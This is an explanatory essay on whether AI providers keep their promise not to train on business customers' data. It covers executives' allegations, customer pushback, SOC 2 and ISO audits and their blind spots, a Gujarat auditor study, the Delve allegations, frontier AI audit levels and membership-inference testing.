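AI developers want this kind of data. They pay professionals to write and grade training examples. GitHub's product chief said data from Microsoft employees had improved Copilot's suggestions, and Anthropic and GitHub both accepted public criticism to train on more of their consumers' data. The US Federal Trade Commission has said that AI companies' desire for data can conflict with their promises to protect it.

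A bankruptcy auction has also put a price on one company's internal data. Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, shut down in May 2026, and its estate auctioned its records. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that Google bid $10 million for about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with financial databases, audits and project documents. Google said the data could help improve its products and AI models. The next-highest bidder, at $7.5 million, was Mercor, a recruiting company that also supplies AI labs with experts to produce training material. Even if the entire price is assigned to the emails and Teams messages, Google bid less than two cents a message.

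That price shows that ordinary office correspondence has value for training. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports experts' view that the data will help to train agents for professional tasks. But the price also suggests that a developer can buy such material lawfully and cheaply. The $50 million gain in the example would pay for five archives at Spirit's price, and a lab that can buy them has less reason to risk its reputation by stealing from customers. However, a defunct airline's old emails are probably less useful than fresh conversations in which professionals correct a model's mistakes, and few companies would sell those while still in business.

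The sale also shows that such deals tend to protect personal privacy. The flight attendants' union objected that the privacy safeguards covered passengers better than employees (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Google then agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, among others, and to let an independent assessor review the data after personal details were removed. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and the judge approved the sale on November 17. The assessor's job is to protect people's identities, but an airline that was still trading would also want to protect what its audits and budgets revealed about the business.

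Removing names does not settle that second concern, as the lawyer Evan Brown explains in *Customer data for AI use* (2026). Brown imagines a manufacturer whose records show that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a machine failure three weeks later. If a vendor trains a shared model on those records, rival manufacturers may get better at predicting failures without seeing the records themselves. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak". Supply contracts carry the same risk, because a few hundred of them would show how far a company usually gives way on price.

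### What Karp and Nadella allege

In July 2026 the heads of two large technology companies warned businesses that AI labs were absorbing this kind of knowledge. One was Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. On CNBC on July 1, he described customers as thinking "I'm going to get no value, and they're going to get my IP", according to The Stack, a technology news site. Tom's Hardware quoted a blunter charge, that the labs "are stealing" their customers' "alpha", a finance term for whatever gives a firm its edge.

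Karp's evidence was what other chief executives had said in private, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026). Such conversations can show that customers are unhappy with what they pay for, but those executives have no way of seeing what happens inside a lab's training runs. Karp was on the programme to discuss a partnership with Nvidia that offers customers AI systems under their own control, and Palantir's shares rose about 9% that day.

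In the Fortune article *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat*, Kahn (2026) found no evidence that the labs were literally taking customers' intellectual property. Kahn saw more reason to worry about "design partners", businesses that test early models and show the labs more of how they work. Anthropic had been developing a design tool with Figma, a design-software company, and Anthropic's product chief sat on Figma's board. Figma withdrew from the launch after discovering that the tool competed with its own product more directly than it had understood. Figma's chief executive reportedly said at a private event that Anthropic had been "not consistently candid". The dispute concerned product plans, and nobody in Kahn's account alleges that Anthropic trained a model on Figma's data.

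An allegation about Cursor, an AI coding tool, bears more directly on the training exclusion. The investor Jason Calacanis claimed that Anthropic had used Cursor's data to help develop its own coding tool, Claude Code. Kahn notes that Calacanis was an early backer of Palantir and that other accusers also had grudges or investments at stake. That is a reason to ask for proof, but it does not make the claim false.

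Kahn also argues that most large companies have little to fear, because Anthropic is not about to build jumbo jets to compete with Boeing. This addresses the worry that a lab will become a competitor, but not Brown's worry that the lab will sell the improved model to a company's existing competitors.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a more theoretical argument on July 12 in an essay called "The Reverse Information Paradox". The title refers to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, but then they no longer need to pay, so sellers risk giving it away. Nadella argued that with AI the risk passes to the buyer, who must reveal proprietary knowledge as well as pay money to get useful answers. In his account, the knowledge escapes through "exhaust", meaning prompts, records of how AI agents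 use tools, and above all the corrections employees make when a model is wrong.

As PPC Land points out, Nadella cited no empirical research and did not estimate how much value escapes in this way. A model learns from a correction only if the provider later trains on it, which the training exclusion forbids. So Nadella's argument holds only if providers break the promise, which his essay gave no evidence of, or if they learn in ways the promise doesn't forbid, such as through usage metadata, feedback buttons and partnerships.

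Microsoft has interests on several sides of this question. It has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*), and it sells the private cloud environments that Nadella recommends. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, Microsoft bills for these tools by use, and companies that build on them come to depend more on its other services, whichever model they run. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which began training on individual programmers' Copilot sessions less than three months before the essay appeared.

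Adam Fish, whose company, Ditto, sells software that works without a cloud connection, made a more specific complaint. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for this reasoning but may never see it. In *Alex Karp was right*, Fish (2026) argues that it is neither "Input" nor "Output" under OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, so the training exclusion may not cover it. If the manufacturer asked a model to summarize the supply contract, the hidden reasoning might repeat every price in that contract.

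Fish offers no evidence that either company trains on such text, but the wording does leave a gap. In its terms for US schools, for instance, Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs", and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that covers reasoning the customer never receives. A provider would have trouble defending a reading that let it train on a customer's prices because the model had copied them into its reasoning. Anthropic's wider denial helps, since "enterprise data" in any ordinary sense includes text derived from a customer's contract. It would be better to settle the matter with a sentence in the provider's agreement with the customer that explicitly covers this reasoning.

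### How large customers reacted

Large customers had begun to push back before either executive spoke. In June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day storage compulsory for its most powerful models. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to businesses who described an "almost allergic reaction" among large customers. The adviser spoke anonymously because their firm works closely with Anthropic. If anything, that relationship makes the remark more credible.

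By September some companies were demanding assurances about their data or limiting which models employees could use and for which tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* summarised reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. Nvidia and Palantir are not typical customers, since they jointly sell an alternative to the labs' services. Tom's Hardware also reported that customers found it hard to learn what usage metadata the labs collect. Anthropic said it aggregates and anonymises such data, and neither company trains on it, according to the article.

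In August, OpenAI used the opportunity to remind businesses that it still offered zero data retention. Anthropic then dropped its retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the reversal to pressure from enterprises. Eligible customers could again use the models without having their data stored until Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud.

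Some of the wider movement away from the labs has other causes. Nolan reports that open-weight models, which a business can download and run itself, accounted for 29% of the traffic through a gateway run by the software company Vercel. Amazon's technology chief told Nolan that companies were switching to save money and to see more of how the technology works. It is hard to tell how much of the switching comes from distrust of the training exclusion.

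These companies were reacting to a storage policy that Anthropic had announced, and none had found evidence of training. Their response shows that they care a lot about their data and can force a provider to change its practices within months once they know what it is doing.

### The case for trusting the promise

A proven training breach would probably be extremely expensive, which is the best argument for believing that providers keep the promise. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the 80% share still held, business customers were paying Anthropic at a rate of about $54 billion a year. Losing a tenth of that for one year would cost over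 $5 billion, so the loss in the deterrence example is quite realistic.

Anthropic could not easily cut its costs to match a smaller income. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. A company in this position would be reckless to risk its main source of income for somewhat better training data, particularly when it can already train on millions of consumer chats.

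Contracts increase the potential loss, because small claims from thousands of customers would add up, and OpenAI's cap on damages does not cover wilful misconduct. Some customers also have strong legal departments and regulators of their own. Anthropic says its discussions about storage involved a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

To keep a breach secret, everyone who knew about it would also have to stay silent. Suppose 50 employees knew, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5% a year, well above the 1% that the earlier example required. Over three years it approaches 14%. If only ten people knew, the annual chance would be about 1%, the threshold in that example. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but in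 practice the same loyalty or fear of losing their company shares might keep many of them silent. Even so, an executive planning a breach would have to trust every engineer who handled the data, including those who later left for a competitor.

The newest pressure comes from investors. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement in the version that takes effect, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that underwrite the sale are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. That gives Goldman Sachs, one of the underwriters, a reason to ask questions about customer data that no single customer could insist on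 having answered. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also discusses the trouble over Fable's data retention, so Anthropic evidently thinks investors should know about its data handling.

Section 11 protects customers only indirectly. It would cover the training promise only if the final prospectus repeated it, or if an undisclosed breach made another statement in the prospectus misleading. Anthropic's September statement was not part of a prospectus, and investors suing over such statements generally have to show that the company knew they were false or was reckless about it. The October filing was also a preliminary version. According to its cover, the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy, so the filing itself is not a government check on anything Anthropic says about data.

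Together, these pressures make a deliberate, company-wide breach seem unlikely, and they justify a lower initial estimate of its probability than the denial alone could. But most of them work only after someone has discovered the breach. Customers cannot leave over training they do not know about, and neither they nor investors can sue over it. Underwriters may ask about it, but they rely largely on what the company's managers know. Employees are the exception, because they can discover a breach from the inside if they recognise it. An engineer who sees a dataset stripped of account details may not know that part of it came from business customers. If a labelling error put the manufacturer's contract in that dataset, nobody would know to report it, and the mistake would be found only if someone traced the data's origin or tested the finished model.

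## What audits and certifications can confirm

A provider can give an auditor access to systems that customers never see, so an auditor could trace a training dataset back to its sources. AI companies already hold many audit reports and certificates, but most of these concern security. A company could earn all of them without any outsider comparing its training data with its business customers' conversations.

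OpenAI's page for business buyers opens with its promise not to train on business data by default. The page also lists SOC 2 Type 2 and four ISO standards, and OpenAI states there that independent third parties regularly audit its infrastructure. It does not say on the page that any of these audits tested the promise, though one may have. The audit reports would show this, but companies usually release them only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. A buyer who wants to know therefore has to request the reports and read the descriptions of the tests.

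### How a SOC 2 examination works

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's description of its system and the controls within it. The company chooses what to describe. A control is a routine meant to prevent or catch a mistake, such as requiring a manager's approval before an engineer can open customer logs. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and only licensed accounting firms may issue the reports. A SOC 2 report is an attestation, not a certification, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". An AICPA vice president discusses this point on a Journal of Accountancy podcast.

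The company's management starts by writing a description of the service, covering the software, people, procedures and data involved, and the main commitments made to customers. It also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the company's controls are good enough to meet those commitments. Management therefore decides where the audited system ends. An AI company could reasonably describe its business chat service as far as the database that stores conversations, and leave out the computers on which researchers assemble training datasets. Even if the accountant's work were flawless, the manufacturer would still not know whether its supply contract had been copied beyond the database.

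Management also chooses which criteria to add to security, which is compulsory. The options are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Availability (whether the service stays up) and processing integrity (whether it does its work completely and accurately) have little to do with training. The security criteria deal largely with access that the company has not authorised. If a research team copied business conversations with its managers' approval, that might not count as a security failure. The confidentiality criteria are more useful to the manufacturer because they cover information the company has agreed to protect, such as prices. The privacy criteria cover personal information, and one of them limits its use to the purposes the company has stated. A report that covers confidentiality and privacy is therefore more useful for checking promises about training than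 one on security alone.

For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Testing involves interviewing staff, inspecting records and sometimes repeating a procedure. If a control operates hundreds of times a year, the accountant tests a sample, for example by picking 25 requests for access to customer logs and checking whether the manager approved each one.

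If two approvals are missing, the accountant lists them as exceptions, often with management's explanation. The accountant may still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for the missing approvals, so a customer who reads only the opinion would not learn about the exceptions.

The description must also address suppliers. The accountant can examine a supplier's controls along with the company's own, but companies more often "carve out" the supplier, describing its role and leaving its controls to someone else's audit. Few customers would object to a carve-out for the cloud company that runs the servers. A carve-out for a contractor whose workers read and rate conversations to produce training data would be more worrying, because the promise depends partly on what that contractor receives.

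An audit report covers a period that has already ended. If that period ends in September and the provider starts a training run in November, customers have to wait for the next report to cover it. Companies often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but the auditor hasn't verified that statement.

A SOC 2 report can be good evidence that a company keeps business customers' data out of training if management lists this exclusion among its commitments, describes the path from the business logs to the training datasets, and has a written control on that path that the accountant tests. If any of these is missing, the accountant can give a clean opinion even if the company has broken its promise.

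### What the ISO certificates cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for how companies manage particular kinds of risk. Accredited bodies audit companies against these standards and issue certificates that normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditor examines the company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to manage the risk.

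ISO 27001 covers information security. A company seeking certification assesses its risks, selects controls and records its choices in a statement of applicability. An auditor would look at the training exclusion only if the company had named misuse of business data in training as a risk and selected a control against it. A company worried mainly about hackers could earn the certificate without naming that risk.

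ISO 27701, a privacy standard, is more relevant. It includes a control that requires a company handling personal data for a customer to use it only for the purposes in the customer's instructions. ISO 27018, which covers personal data in public clouds, has a similar rule. OpenAI lists both. Training a general model on the two signatories' names without the customer's instruction would break these rules, so an auditor has reason to ask about it. But like the GDPR's rules for processors, they do not cover the prices, which are not personal data.

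ISO 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI. Its provisions include documenting where the data for a company's AI systems comes from. Of the standards discussed here, it brings auditors closest to the training datasets. But the auditor judges whether the company has a sound process for recording origins, and checks a sample of records to see whether staff follow it. A dataset could pass with a tidy record that wrongly gives its source as "consumer conversations".

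| Document | What the outsider examines | When it would test the training exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of controls on one date | It could cover the design of a control on training data, but not whether the control worked |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design, and operation over a period | When the description includes the path to the training datasets and the accountant tests a control on it |
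| ISO 27001 | Management of information security | When the company has identified this risk and selected a control for it |
| ISO 27701 and 27018 | Management of personal data | When the auditor follows personal data from business accounts into training, within the certificate's scope |
| ISO 42001 | Management of AI systems | When the auditor checks the recorded origins of training data against the actual sources |

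Certificates also give customers less detail than a SOC 2 Type II report. A certificate usually gives the standard, the dates and a short statement of scope, whereas the Type II report lists each test and its result. If the statement of scope mentioned only "the provision of cloud services", a customer could not tell whether it included model training.

### Sampling a filter

Suppose a provider has a written control, a filter that removes business accounts every time its data pipeline runs. The pipeline runs many thousands of times a year, and the filter fails in 1% of those runs. If the accountant samples 25 runs, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99^25, or about 78%, so the accountant would find a failure only about 22% of the time. With a sample of 300, the accountant would find one about 95% of the time.

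In the purchasing manager's example, a clean audit that catches 22% of breaches would lower a 5% estimate of a breach to only 3.9%.

Rare failures are much harder to find. If the filter failed once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 25 runs would have a 0.25% chance of including the bad one, and a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance. One failure in 10,000 is a good record for many controls, such as approvals, but a single bad run of the filter could put a whole day of business conversations into a dataset that a model may train on for weeks.

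In practice the accountant might not test even 25 runs. Software normally does the same thing each time, so accountants often test an automated control such as this filter once, then check that nobody could change it without approval. This is sensible for a payroll calculation but works less well for a filter that depends on labels from other systems. If those systems marked the manufacturer's account as personal, the filter would work as designed and let the supply contract through. An accountant could inspect all 10,000 runs, find that the filter had removed every conversation marked "business", and report no exceptions.

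The accountant samples from a list that the provider supplies, so even a larger sample would not reveal a second pipeline missing from that list. A research team might have built one to try out an idea, with its own copy of the logs and no filter.

### The customer's own right to audit

European law gives some customers a right to audit. Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR requires processors to prove compliance and allow audits, including inspections. In its data processing addendum, Anthropic promises to handle personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, which gives an auditor a clear rule to test. OpenAI also offers its business customers a data processing addendum.

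Providers of shared online services commonly attach conditions to this audit right. The provider first delivers its existing SOC 2 report and certificates. The customer may request an inspection only if these do not answer its question, or after a security incident or a regulator's request. An inspection then usually requires advance notice, a confidentiality agreement and an agreed scope, and the customer often pays. Providers have decent reasons for these conditions, since one with thousands of customers can't host thousands of inspections, and one customer's auditor shouldn't read another customer's conversations.

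This arrangement can leave the customer without an answer about the training exclusion. If the manufacturer asks whether the provider trained on its contract, the provider may answer with a SOC 2 report whose scope ends at the log database. The manufacturer should reply that the report does not cover the question and ask for information that does. Article 28(3)(h) refers to "all information necessary", so the provider would have trouble arguing that such a report was enough.

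The manufacturer could ask for the name of the control that keeps business data out of training, the page of the report where the accountant tested it, and the list of systems that can read the business logs. A provider could supply all three without an on-site inspection. Few customers would get much more. A firm that pays $20,000 a year has little bargaining power and no staff who could assess a training pipeline. The legal right to audit also covers only personal data, unless the contract extends it to prices and other business secrets. A large bank could insist on more, and several customers could jointly appoint one auditor.

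### Who picks and pays the auditor

A company that needs a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Professional rules still require the auditor to be independent. The best evidence on how well such rules work under this arrangement comes from a field far from software.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet factories under this scheme reported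 paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

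Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The pattern was strongest for airborne particulates. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the engineering colleges measured the same plants and found 59% over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time gave more truthful readings under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

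The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change had the most effect. False reports became less common but did not stop. The 29% figure can't be applied to SOC 2, because a large accounting firm has a licence and a valuable reputation to lose, while the auditors in Gujarat worked in a system that factories, auditors and the regulator all considered unreliable. Still, Gujarat's formal safeguards closely resembled those in other professions, and they did not stop auditors from inventing results for clients who could replace them.

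Repeat visits may be the hardest part of pollution audits to copy when auditing training data. An engineering college could send someone back to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but a second auditor of training data would need the provider to have kept the same logs and datasets and to open them again.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous post accused Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), whose writer claims to work for a former client, alleges that the audit firms merely signed them. The post also describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public page that listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. Delve reportedly cut its price for this client from $15,000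 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and 200 hours of security testing included. Even if the whole fee went to the testing, it would come to $30 an hour. As in Gujarat, the fee was a warning sign because it was too low to plausibly pay for the work.

A leaked spreadsheet gave access to hundreds of Delve clients' reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, with the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

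Delve denies the allegations. It told customers and the press that it does not issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what the writer calls fabricated evidence consists of standard templates. In a video on April 3, its founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They also said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. By then Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". The removal may reflect the investor's confidence in Delve, but it is not a finding of fraud.

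The auditors could have done real tests and still produced the repeated wording, because their opinions follow a standard form and a copied typing error proves only that the reports share a template. The allegation that some conclusions were written before the period they covered had ended is more serious. A template would be hard to accept as an explanation for that, because no auditor can know in May that a control worked until August.

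Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports the AICPA's response. The article does not mention Delve, but it describes the same pattern. Under the AICPA's guidance, SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards, and reviewers should class them as "nonconforming". Accounting firms already review each other's work, but a reviewer who looks at only one SOC 2 engagement may miss copying, which shows up only when engagements are compared. The AICPA therefore told reviewers who see warning signs to select several engagements, often about five, and compare them. It also planned to start contacting the leaders of such reviews directly on June 1.

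The allegations concern Delve's clients, which include AI start-ups, and not OpenAI or Anthropic. They matter to the manufacturer mainly because of the software vendor that manages its supply contracts. A small vendor that needed a SOC 2 report quickly to win a customer is the kind of company that buys a service like Delve's. IANS advises companies to ask for written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out its own tests, and to find out whether the audit firm has a business relationship with the software platform. The manufacturer could ask its vendor about both, but the answers would not help much if the auditor was honest but never checked whether customer data was used for training.

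### What an audit of the training exclusion would examine

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) direct an auditor to collect a developer's existing SOC 2 and ISO reports and then confirm that they cover the training environments and data pipelines. The alliance is an industry body, and its STAR scheme is also on OpenAI's list. A customer can ask any provider whether its reports cover these systems. If they don't, they have little bearing on the promise not to train on customer data.

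The auditor and the provider would first need to agree on the claim to test. "We do not train on business data" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, between two specified dates, no input or output from a commercial account entered a dataset for any model, including small safety classifiers, unless the customer had opted in or submitted feedback.

An auditor who starts with the provider's list of pipelines will miss any that the provider left out, so it is better to start with the models. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests obtaining a complete inventory of the models a developer built or changed during the period, then comparing it with the logs of training jobs and the systems that release models. A job in the logs with no matching model needs an explanation. The provider also supplies these logs, but quietly removing a job from several systems takes more effort and more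 people than leaving a pipeline off a list.

For each training run, the auditor would trace the dataset back to its sources. This could fail if the provider had already removed the account details, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with consumer conversations. So the auditor should also start from the business logs and trace where the data went. Storage systems can record every program and person that reads from them. If the records show that the support tool, the misuse detector and an unfamiliar script read the business logs in March, the auditor can ask who wrote the script and where its output went. Checking these records would catch a researcher's private copy, which a review of the official pipeline would miss.

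The auditor also needs to test the labels separately, and might choose accounts that are easy to mislabel, such as an employee who moved from a personal plan to a company one halfway through a conversation, or a customer who bought through a reseller. Checking 50 such accounts would probably reveal more than checking 500 ordinary ones.

A computer could also compare the text itself by calculating a short code, or fingerprint, for each passage in the business logs and looking for matching codes in the training data. This would cover all the logs and training data instead of a sample, and the auditor would not have to read any of the customers' text. But providers typically delete business logs after about 30 days, so almost nothing would be left to compare by the time of an annual audit. The provider would have to run the comparison before each deletion or keep the fingerprints. Under zero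 data retention, there may be no logs at any stage. Storing logs only briefly lowers the risk of a breach, but it also removes some of the evidence that would show whether one had happened.

Auditors can avoid this problem by keeping their own copies of the data they submit. They could open several business accounts under ordinary names, submit invented supply contracts over the year, and later search the assembled training datasets for them. The provider would not know which accounts to treat with special care. A few dozen planted contracts would probably expose a filter that had stopped excluding business data altogether, but could easily miss an error that affected one customer in a thousand.

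Last, the auditor would check the exceptions. If a customer's data was used in training, there should be a record of who opted in and when, or of the feedback that allowed the company to use the conversation. An audit that found 40 such customers, six of them without consent from anyone authorized to give it, would be more useful to buyers than a clean opinion on security.

### How deep an audit has to go

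*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits of leading AI developers by how much confidence the audits justify. The proposal is aimed at claims about safety and security, but much of the access it calls for would also help auditors check the promise not to train on business customers' data. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in the idea, but they are candid about what each grade would miss.

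Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and largely takes the company's statements about training at face value. Such an audit would add little to the company's own denial that it trains on business customers' data. At the second level, the auditor spends months inside the company, examines samples of training logs, parts of the training data and records of how the company uses its computing hardware, and interviews staff. This can reveal carelessness and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. But Brundage and colleagues accept that it can't detect problems in systems outside the sample or undisclosed training runs.

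The third level is meant to close that gap. Auditors stay for years, may examine any system, and compare the company's total use of computing hardware with the training runs it has declared. A large secret run would leave unexplained hours on thousands of chips. In the proposal's example, however, the auditors confirm that no hidden run exceeded "the agreed threshold". Refining an existing model on a few million business conversations takes far less computing than training a new one, so it might stay below such a threshold. Protecting the manufacturer would therefore require much more detailed records of hardware use than detecting a secret new flagship model would. The fourth level, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, is for cases where the company may be actively deceiving its auditors.

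In January 2026 the researchers thought the second level would become achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. They considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible with existing methods. It may be most sensible for business customers to demand the second level, since an accident is more likely than a deliberate breach. Auditors who could read the pipelines, had months to work and chose where to look would have a fair chance of finding a bad label or a forgotten copy of the logs. A customer that suspected a deliberate, well-hidden breach would need at least the third level.

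Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. A developer may have dozens of models, including experimental versions and ones adapted for particular customers. A clean result for the flagship model's dataset wouldn't cover a smaller model that another team trained on different data. Audits also go out of date, so the researchers recommend that a finding lapse automatically once the conditions behind it change. An auditor would then need to recheck the training exclusion whenever the provider adds a data source or rebuilds the system that labels accounts.

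The proposal also resembles Gujarat in how auditors are paid. At the third level, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. For instance, customers could contribute to an industry fund that would choose the auditor and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

### Cost, secrecy and security

One reasonable objection from providers is the expense. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the higher ones. The time engineers spend explaining their systems would add to that. The largest developers can afford this, and an audit limited to one promise should cost less than one that covers the whole company's safety. But $1 million could be more than a small software vendor's annual profit. Such a vendor might do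 better to show that it keeps no copy of its clients' text, or to accept a contract that lets a large client inspect its few data pipelines.

Secrecy is a more serious worry, because the make-up of a training dataset is among a lab's most valuable secrets, and an auditor who works for several labs could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Proposed remedies include having auditors work on the company's premises, splitting the audit so that no one person sees everything, and using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers, whose members see confidential data but stay out of business decisions. The auditor can also publish a short conclusion and give the full report only to the company's board. Companies already let financial auditors and prospective buyers see sensitive records on similar terms. An audit of the training exclusion also needs less access than a safety audit,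 because the auditor has to find out whether the dataset contains business data, not why the rest of it works so well. Cryptographic proofs about training data might eventually reduce the need for access further.

Giving auditors more access also creates more ways for data to leak. An auditor with a copy of the business logs would be an obvious target for hackers, and customers might well object that a confidentiality check had exposed their contracts to another company. Auditors can limit this risk by working on devices that the provider monitors and by comparing fingerprints instead of reading text. They can also use secure computing environments, which let them run a test without seeing the underlying data and prevent the company from seeing or influencing the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out PySyft, software that does this, though at the time of the proposal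 only on small systems not in commercial use.

If a provider refuses an auditor's request without justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. Customers can apply a milder version of this rule. The contents of a provider's datasets are valuable, so refusing to reveal them doesn't suggest that the provider has broken its promise. It has much less reason to refuse to say whether its latest SOC 2 report includes a control on the path from business logs to training data, because the answer would hardly help a competitor.

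## Testing a model for traces of customer data

A customer who can't send an auditor into the provider's systems can still test the finished model. The manufacturer could check the model's output for signs that the provider trained on the supply contract. Other outside checks don't cover the training itself. Intercepting network traffic, for instance, shows what leaves a company's computers, but any training happens later, on the provider's computers.

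The usual method is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text measures how badly it predicted the tokens that came next. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a token given a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one given a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6. The loss on the whole text is usually the average. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss on the supply contract would suggest that the model was trained on it.

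### Why a low loss is not proof

A model can also have a low loss on a supply contract it never trained on, because much of the contract is standard wording that appears in thousands of public documents. To call the loss unusually low, the manufacturer needs to know what it would have been if the provider had kept its promise. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the model did not train on the text. The false positive rate is how often a test would indicate that the model did train on it when the null hypothesis is true.

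Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no outsider can establish the test's false positive rate for a commercial model. Measuring it directly would mean training the same model many times without the contract and counting how often the test still flagged the contract as training data. An outsider has neither the dataset nor the exact training procedure, and could hardly afford the computing.

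Researchers have tried several substitutes, such as running the test on texts written after the provider stopped collecting data, which the model can't have seen. But newer texts mention newer products, prices and events, and a model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but limits the test to that short window. Developers also sometimes add later data without changing the official cutoff date.

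Another substitute is to compare a published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues show the problem by imagining that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published a novel about "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still predict the Potter version more easily, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites about Harry Potter.

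A private contract is quoted and discussed in fewer places than a famous novel, but other people have copies. The supplier has one, and so do both companies' lawyers, any of whom might paste it into a personal chatbot account. If the model trained on that chat, a membership test could correctly detect the contract even though the provider had kept its promise about the manufacturer's business account.

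### Error rates on language models

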